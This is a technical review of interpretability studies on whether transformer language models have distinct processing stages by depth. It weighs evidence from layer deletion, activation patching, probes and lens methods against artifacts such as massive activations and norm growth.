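Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted a layer by passing the residual stream straight to the next one, and swapped two layers by running the later one first. On one million tokens of varied text, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust.

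Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic and made the models' next-token predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, and swaps did less harm than deletions.

Other deletion tests had similar results. Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that removing certain early layers individually can reduce performance to nearly random guessing, while removing most others does little harm. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Llama 2 7B's performance declined only gradually as the researchers skipped more of its middle layers.

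These results are evidence that the first layer is special, and in some models the last layer too. They don't support a boundary at mid-depth, because deleting layers on either side of it does little harm. Deleting early layers could do more damage even if they don't form a separate stage. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) points out that deleting a layer changes the input to every later layer, so deleting a shallow layer should do more harm than deleting a deep one.

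### How deletion can share the artifact

Deleting the layer that writes the massive activations also removes them. Zeroing these activations in Llama 2 7B was enough to ruin its predictions, so deleting layer 2 of that model could ruin its predictions too, even if the layer did nothing else important. A researcher who used massive activations to place a boundary at layer 2, and then confirmed it by deleting the layer, would have detected the same artifact twice.

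Deleting a layer that cancels massive activations is probably less harmful. It would spoil the prediction at the affected token, but other tokens could attend to that token in only the few layers that remain.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found that zeroing massive activations badly damaged some models and barely affected others, with no clear way to predict which. In GPT-2, zeroing them hardly changed perplexity, so they probably don't explain why its first layer is crucial. That explanation is harder to rule out for Pythia, because zeroing a few activations roughly halved the accuracy of its 160-million-parameter model.

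Norm growth can also add to the damage from deleting a layer. *Prune&Comp* (2025) measured how much each layer of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increases the size of the activations. The largest increase exceeded 70 percent and came in the early layers. Deleting such a layer leaves the residual stream with a smaller norm than usual, so every later update changes its direction more than it normally would.

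*A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) corrects this mismatch with a fixed matrix at the cut. The matrix spreads outliers over many coordinates and then rescales them. With 5 of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers removed, the corrected model kept 94.15 percent of its question-answering performance, compared with 90.84 percent for a leading earlier method. A fixed rescaling can't redo the work of five layers, so part of the usual damage must come from the mismatch.

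*Ghosted Layers* (2026) also puts a linear map at the cut and fits it to the original model's activations on both sides. The map may reproduce some of the deleted layers' computation, which makes it useful for repairing a model but less useful for separating the effects of scale from those of lost computation.

### A deletion that preserves the massive activation

A researcher could separate the two effects by deleting a layer for ordinary tokens only:

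ordinary token: new vector = old vector

token with massive activations: new vector = old vector + the layer's usual update

No published study appears to have tried this proposal. Chen and colleagues come closest, but their patch suppresses the outliers instead of preserving them.

The test is exact when the massive activations are at the first token. That token receives information only from itself, so if every layer runs normally there, its keys and values are the same at every layer as in the intact model. For later tokens with massive activations, the researcher would have to insert vectors saved from the intact model, which also carry some of the original context.

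Suppose deleting layer 7 changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 6.0, while deleting either neighbour changes them by 0.3. If keeping layer 7 for only the first token lowers the divergence to 0.4, the massive activations caused nearly all the extra damage. If the divergence stays near 6.0, the layer does something important for ordinary tokens. Keeping the layer for only the tenth token would be a suitable control. Rescaling the ordinary tokens' residual stream vectors to their usual average length would also show how much of the damage comes from those vectors being shorter.

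### Skipping layers and measuring later tokens

Csordás, Manning and Potts used deletion differently in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on 10 school mathematics problems. If uₗ is layer l's normal update and ūₗ is its update after the skip, then

relative change = ‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

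Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Each reported change is the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so one unusual token could determine the result.

The researchers also measured each layer's effect on later tokens by skipping the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring what changed after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few near the top. Yet when skipped at every position, these layers were about as important for predictions as the earlier ones. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute results that later tokens can reuse.

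The measures in the study depend on vector length to different degrees.

| Measure | How vector length affects it |
|---|---|
| Size of an update relative to the stream | Directly, because it divides by the stream's length |
| Relative change in later updates | Indirectly, because skipping an update turns a long stream less |
| Change in output probabilities | Indirectly, for the same reason |

A late layer may therefore seem to matter less only because the stream has grown by the time the layer adds its update.

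But norm growth can't easily explain why late layers affect current and later tokens differently, because those layers still had a large effect on current predictions despite the same large residual stream norm. This difference is therefore better evidence for a mid-depth change than the drop in relative update size is.

Two other explanations remain. A layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so deeper layers should have less influence on later tokens in any transformer. A boundary claim therefore needs a drop sharper than that decline. The skipped positions also include the first token, so skipping a layer that writes massive activations could disrupt every later token. That would exaggerate the importance of one or a few early layers, but it wouldn't produce a drop halfway through the model.

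Another experiment replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. On a simple arithmetic problem, replacing a token's vector mattered until about the middle of the Llama models and had little effect in later layers. This fits the skipping results, though it comes from individual prompts.

The pattern isn't universal, so finding a midpoint boundary in Llama doesn't establish that other models have one. In Qwen3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently of one another. The model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moved most of that information.

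### Following information from token to token

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* used it on short stories about family relationships. Changing "brother" to "father" in the middle of a story, for instance, might change the correct answer from "brother" to "uncle". The researchers ran the changed story, replaced one token's vector at one layer with its counterpart from the original story, and measured how far the original answer returned:

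recovery = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

D is the original answer's logit minus the new answer's logit. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference. The researchers set negative values to 0.

If patching the changed word at layer 10 restores the answer, the final token doesn't yet have all the information it needs from that word. If patching the final token at that layer restores the answer, the information has already arrived. The model transfers the information at the depth where recovery moves from one token to the other.

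Massive activations at the first token can't directly affect the patching measurement, because both stories begin with the same token and its vectors are identical in the two runs. A large coordinate at a later token also cancels out if it has the same value in both runs. Attention sinks could still influence when information moves between tokens, so patching isn't completely independent of the artifact.

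The study found that models generally started moving information across tokens earlier when the chain of relationships was longer. In some of the larger models, plausible answers also appeared in the logit lens several layers sooner for easier stories. Massive activations usually begin at the same layer whatever the prompt, so they can't explain a boundary that moves with difficulty. The patching results come from at most 30 stories per setting, all ones where the changed word altered the model's answer.

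### Comparing models with and without large outliers

If an artifact causes a boundary, the boundary should be missing from models without the artifact. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) provides data for such a comparison. It trains linear probes on 25 models to detect a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. It also counts how many principal components are needed to explain most of the variance at each layer.

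The table gives results for English. Each pair of accuracies is from the start and the middle of the model.

| Model | Components for 50 percent of variance, middle layer | Components for 90 percent, middle layer | Inflection accuracy | Lexeme accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 1 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1 | 1 | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 1 | 0.91, 0.96 | 0.85, 0.61 |
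| Gemma 2 2B | 8 | 794 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.94, 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2,051 | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.86, 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 310 | 2,279 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.83, 0.76 |

The geometry differs greatly between models. One component explains at least 90 percent of the variance in the first three models, while it takes more than 2,000 in Llama and OLMo. The largest activations are around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama and OLMo.

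Inflection accuracy doesn't divide the models in the same way, since it rises slightly by the middle of all six and then stays high. The lexeme results are less clear. Lexeme accuracy falls more in the first three models than in Llama and OLMo, but it falls most in Gemma, which has no such collapse in its middle layer. Probes trained on random labels come within 12 to 17 percentage points of the lexeme accuracies in the middle layers, so much of that accuracy probably reflects memorized word forms.

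The probes and the component counts therefore measure different things. A single direction can dominate the variance while a probe can still recover inflection almost perfectly from the rest of the vector. If a geometry measure shows a boundary in GPT-2 XL and an inflection probe doesn't, the geometry alone is poor evidence that the model has begun to process inflection differently.

The comparison doesn't show that Llama lacks massive activations. Li and Subramani used only the vectors of selected words, so they would have missed a massive activation at the BOS token, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in LLaMA3 8B. In models without a BOS token, the sample may include the word that carries the massive activations. Some of the difference between the models may come from which tokens the study sampled. The comparison between tools is still fair, because both were applied to the same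 words.

Li and Subramani also tested whether adding a vector could change the inflection that a probe detected. They report in the abstract that this worked less well in layers with strong compression, but in the detailed results the only notable drop is in DeBERTa-v3-Large, which has no collapse in its middle layer. The test also measured the probe's response, not the model's output, so it doesn't show that compression changes what the model does.

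### Attention patterns and neuron weights

Massive activations can change attention patterns as well as the residual stream's geometry, so the two may not be independent evidence. Lad and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens, which falls with depth. More attention to the first token can lower this share even if the model treats the other tokens exactly as before. Preventing massive activations in LLaMA3 8B eliminated its attention sinks, so in that model the sinks and the geometry have a common cause.

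A simple correction is to leave out the first token:

local share = attention to previous five tokens / (1 − attention to first token)

Suppose a head gives 60 percent of its attention to the previous five tokens and 10 percent to the first token. At a later layer, another head gives 20 percent to the previous five and 70 percent to the first. The raw local share falls from 60 to 20 percent, but with the first token excluded, it is 67 percent for both heads. A boundary that disappears after this correction came from the attention sink at the first token. A boundary that remains could mean that attention reaches further back or that it spreads over more tokens, and distinguishing the two would need a separate measurement.

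Neuron types are more independent evidence because a researcher can identify them from the weights alone. Lad and colleagues identified prediction and suppression neurons by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every vocabulary item. The number of prediction neurons peaked at about 85 percent of the model's depth.

No prompt can change these counts, so massive activations and norm growth during a run can't affect them. But the method uses the same output matrix as the logit lens, so neither will detect information that early neurons write in a format later layers must translate. Agreement between neuron counts and the logit lens is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between neuron counts and patching. The counts also don't measure how often the neurons are active.

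### Ranking the evidence

The table lists the evidence by how much it shares with residual-stream measurements, from least to most. The order is a judgement and could change for a different artifact.

| Evidence | How it could still share a cause |
|---|---|
| Neuron types from weights | Uses the same output matrix as the logit lens |
| Activation patching at ordinary tokens | Attention sinks may affect when information moves |
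| Deletion that preserves massive activations (proposed) | The stream may have the wrong length after the cut |
| Effect of skipping a layer on later tokens' predictions | The skip also changes the first token |
| Ordinary layer deletion or swapping | The change can remove massive activations and alter the stream's length |
| Attention patterns | Sinks reduce attention to other tokens, unless the researcher corrects for them |
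| Size of updates relative to the stream | Depends directly on the stream's length |
| Probes and geometry compared across models | Read the same residual vectors as the original tools |

A method must be able to detect the claimed change, so the most independent method isn't always the most useful. Patching and the later-token experiment can test whether a model stops moving information between tokens at layer 40, but neuron counts can't. For a claim that early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words, corrected attention patterns are more relevant than patching or the later-token experiment, even though they rank lower in the table.

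## Judging three published claims of agreement

A reader can apply the same checks to published papers, even without the saved vectors. The three claims below, all from 2026, use different tools, so an artifact that could undermine one may hardly affect another.

### Two papers with similar proportions

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* divides eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models into three phases that take up, on average, 19.8, 59.0 and 21.2 percent of the depth, which puts the boundaries at about 20 and 79 percent. The Mix-Compress-Refine proposal puts its boundaries at 20 and 85 percent. This similarity may not mean that the two papers confirm each other.

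The three-phase study looked for boundaries in the corrections made by tuned lenses, not in the residual stream itself. It trained a tuned lens for each layer and found the directions the lens corrects most strongly. It kept the top 5, 10 or 15 percent of these directions and measured how closely they overlap with the next layer's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap rises in the first phase, stays nearly level in the second and falls in the third.

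This design limits the effect of outliers, although the paper mentions no step that removes first tokens. In a model with 5,120 coordinates, the top 5 percent is 256 directions, so three outlier coordinates could change the average overlap by only about 1 percent. The overlap also doesn't depend on the overall size of the corrections.

The overlap may depend on the size of the layers' updates, however. If a layer barely changes the stream, the lenses before and after it need nearly the same correction, so their overlap will be high. Updates grow up to tenfold in the third phase, which could account for the fall in overlap there. Plotting each update's length as a share of the stream's length, alongside the overlap, would show whether the two curves bend at the same layers.

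The proportions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method always places one breakpoint in each half of the model. If the overlap followed a parabola, the breakpoints would fall at 25 and 75 percent of the depth, giving phases of 25, 50 and 25 percent, each within one standard deviation of the study's average. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, these boundaries would match the Mix-Compress-Refine boundaries too.

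How the phases grow with model depth is better evidence of a real pattern. With a parabola, each outer phase would gain a quarter of a layer for every layer added to the model. In the Qwen models, the first phase gains 0.11 layers per added layer and the third gains none. In the OLMo models, they gain 0.26 and 0.11, so only OLMo's first phase grows at about the rate a parabola would produce.

But if the outer phases each span a nearly fixed number of layers, the average percentages depend on which models the researchers chose. Two outer phases of six layers would each take up 20 percent of a 30-layer model and 10 percent of a 60-layer one. The Mix-Compress-Refine figure also varies, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the mixing phase lasts anywhere from one layer to about 20 percent of the depth.

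Comparing boundaries within one model would be more informative. The three-phase study includes Qwen2.5 14B, where massive activations begin at layer 5 of 48 (10 percent of the depth) and start to cancel at layer 45 (94 percent). A boundary at the study's average of 79 percent would be at layer 38, seven layers before the cancellation starts.

The two papers also describe the middle phase differently. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that matrix entropy collapses there. The three-phase study found that effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors occupy, peaks near the first boundary and then stays roughly level. Effective rank is commonly defined as the exponential of an entropy, so one would expect it to collapse too.

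The formulas may explain the difference. Matrix entropy uses squared singular values, while some versions of effective rank use unsquared ones, which give a single long vector much less weight. For one vector of length 100 and 511 perpendicular vectors of length 1, the effective rank is 1.6 with squared values and about 288 with unsquared ones. Both papers could therefore have measured correctly without having found the same phase.

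Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also cite a mid-network change that other researchers found in the depth-efficiency experiments as "independent validation" of their account. But a change near 50 percent of the depth falls inside the compression phase, where their account has no boundary. Even if the finding is independent, it can't validate boundaries at 20 and 85 percent.

The three-phase study similarly compares its phases with the three phases in a mathematical theory of encoder models. The theory's first phase involves a collapse onto few directions, whereas effective rank rises in the study's first phase. The theory's last phase is slow and the study's is abrupt, as the researchers acknowledge. The two accounts agree mainly on the number of phases.

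The late boundary is the best supported in the three-phase study. The logit lens's top prediction matches the final token at 3 to 10 percent of positions in the second phase and 30 to 50 percent in the third. In all eight models, updates also align most with the stream in the third phase. These results show a change in the format and size of what the layers write. The researchers say their interpretation of the phases still lacks causal tests.

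### A middle stage of rule-level reasoning

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that outer layers mainly preserve and route information while middle layers convert it into abstract rules. They studied three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B-IT.

Their main test uses patterns such as ABBA, the pattern of both "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They wrote sequences in two vocabularies that share no words and saved the vectors at the last position. At each layer, they computed CKA between the two vocabularies' vectors. They also trained a linear probe to recognize the pattern from the layer's update in one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. Both CKA and probe accuracy were higher in the models' interior layers.

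Gemma's curves were noisier. Zhang and colleagues argue that its middle stage is not just an artifact of activation magnitude, since CKA and the probe show compatible trends.

The argument rules out a general increase in vector length as the explanation for the agreement. The paper's version of CKA sets its scale from the median distance between vectors, so lengthening all of them by the same factor doesn't change the result. The same lengthening could change the accuracy of the L2-penalized probe, which apparently uses unstandardized updates. The argument doesn't rule out a huge coordinate that varies between sequences, because that could affect both tools.

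The design of the experiment is more convincing than this argument. Using the last position avoids the massive activations at the first token, though not the effects of attention sinks. Probing updates avoids the similarity that comes from the running sum. Most importantly, a feature unrelated to the pattern can't help a probe recognize that pattern in words the probe wasn't trained on. An artifact could shift the layer where accuracy peaks, but it couldn't produce above-chance accuracy at every layer.

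According to the paper's appendix, the CKA patterns include both three-word and four-word ones, which weakens the evidence. CKA between the vocabularies would be 1 even if a layer's vectors encoded only pattern length. The probe avoids this problem because its patterns all have four words.

However, each probe sequence ends with the first three words of a new example, and those words alone narrow the six possible patterns to two. The prefix ABB, for example, leaves only ABBA and ABBB. A layer that merely detected repeated words in the prefix could reach 50 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Only accuracy above 50 percent would show that the layer also uses the complete examples earlier in the sequence.

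The claimed agreement across models is also loose. Zhang and colleagues don't define a rule for locating the stage's edges, and they count a pattern as consistent if it is strongest away from the outermost layers. In Qwen3-4B, the region they identify is in the early-to-middle layers. If any peak outside the first four and last four layers of a 36-layer model counted, a randomly placed peak would count 78 percent of the time, and three independent ones would all count 47 percent of the time.

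The ablations provide a different kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues first scored each attention head by how the length of its output varied together with those of other heads during generation. A high score means that pairs of heads jointly carry information that neither carries alone. High-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. Removing them first lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems fastest, removing heads at random lowered it more slowly, and removing the lowest-scoring heads first did the least harm.

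This makes it unlikely that the scores are only noise. But the high-scoring heads might matter because of the layers they are in, not the property the score measures. Removing random heads from the same layers would separate these explanations. Testing tasks that need little abstraction would also help, since a drop in mathematics performance doesn't show that the model has lost abstract rules in particular.

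Zhang and colleagues also skipped whole layers and found that skipping middle layers changed the updates made by later layers the most. The test would be stronger in Qwen3-4B if layer 7, where massive activations begin, still ran normally at the first token.

The study gives good evidence that interior layers write information about patterns and that this information carries over to new words. It doesn't establish where a reasoning stage begins or ends, or whether its boundaries are sharp.

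### The workspace band

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reads concepts from a "workspace band", a range of middle layers that the researchers chose separately for each of five models. The idea comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which proposed that these layers hold concepts the model can report and reason with.

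Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the residual stream affects the final layer at the same position and later ones, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J, and the lens is

prediction = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The logit lens is the special case where J leaves h unchanged. Each vocabulary item also has a J-lens vector at every layer, which is the direction that most directly raises that item's score.

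They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A CKA heatmap of the J-lens vectors showed three blocks, with the middle one running from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth. Four other statistics changed near the same layers:

- how often the lens predicts the model's next token
- how sharply its scores concentrate on a few tokens
- how long its top token persists across positions
- how many dimensions the J-lens vectors span

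All five measurements come from the same lens, so their agreement adds little evidence. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could be an artifact of the method, because the J-lens might miss reportable concepts in early layers. They also note that some models change more gradually and that sampling only 25 layers exaggerates the sharpness of the blocks. Neighbouring sampled layers are about 4 percent of the model's depth apart.

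The lens itself partly produces the upper edge. J must approach the identity matrix near the final layer, where the lens's readout becomes the model's own output. Some shift toward next-token prediction is therefore inevitable, though the lens doesn't determine how abrupt the shift is.

Massive activations could affect the lower edge. Just before they arise, a small change at the first token can have a very large effect on the next few layers. If the average includes first tokens, these effects might dominate J and make the early J-lens vectors span few dimensions. Recomputing J without first tokens would test this.

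Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting vector lay along the line from one pure country to the other. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38 percent of the depth onward, it stayed near one end and then switched abruptly to the other as the proportions changed.

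This is the best evidence for the lower edge. The measurement compares vectors at the same token and layer, so a constant outlier cancels out and overall length doesn't matter. The switch stays about equally sharp in later layers, which fits a transition better than steady sharpening. Each layer could still sharpen the response a little, in which case 38 percent would only be where the sharpening becomes obvious. The test covers only 16 pairs of country names, and artificial mixtures may not behave like ordinary ambiguity.

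The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across ranges of layers. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to nearly zero, while most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less. This is evidence that these directions play a role in reasoning. Testing the band's edges would require removing the same number of directions from equally wide ranges of layers inside and outside the band.

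*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* bases its bands on the same kinds of measurement. It gives no numerical rule for the edges, which the researchers judged from all the curves together. They fixed the bands before looking at their task results, so they couldn't choose layers that favored their method. This protects the comparison between methods from that bias, but it doesn't test whether the bands are real.

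The table compares these bands with the two earlier accounts.

| Account and model | First boundary (percent of depth) | Second boundary (percent of depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Three phases, average of eight models | 20 | 79 |
| Mix-Compress-Refine | Up to 20 | 85 |
| Workspace band, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 92 |
| Workspace band, Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 91 |
| Workspace band, Gemma-3-12B | 13 | 92 |
| Workspace band, Qwen3-14B | 15 | 93 |
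| Workspace band, Qwen3.6-27B | 13 | 92 |
| Workspace band, Llama-3.3-70B | 43 | 94 |

The upper edges of the workspace bands agree closely, but the lower edges range from 13 to 43 percent of the model's depth. In Qwen3-14B, the band starts at layer 6 and massive activations start at layer 7, so the two may be related. Massive activations are a less likely explanation for the lower edge in Llama-3.3-70B, where the band starts at layer 34 of 80.

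The R-lens, a newer method designed to read early layers more faithfully, gives another reason to doubt the lower edges. In the multi-token study, it ranked the target concept among the top ten 15 to 24 percentage points more often than the J-lens did. But those results cover only layers inside the bands, and the two lenses generated different candidates. Choosing the bands again with the R-lens would show whether the lower edges move to earlier layers.

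Outside reactions to the original paper are mixed. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, accepts its key claims and expects the J-lens to be useful but limited. Erik Hoel's criticism in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* mostly concerns whether the method can track consciousness. According to AXRLab's *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, Hoel also notes that Anthropic's released code shows no clear three-part structure in open-weight models. The same article describes the outcome of Nanda's replication on an open-weight model as more positive.

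The multi-token study partly answers Hoel's objection because it found a coherent middle range in all five open-weight models. But without a fixed rule for where that range starts and ends, another team might place the edges differently.

The large difference between the two Llama models allows a good test of whether the lower edge marks a real change. If it does, the abrupt switch between countries should appear around layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and around layer 34 in Llama-3.3-70B. If the switch appears at a similar relative depth in both, the J-lens is probably misplacing the edge in at least one of them.
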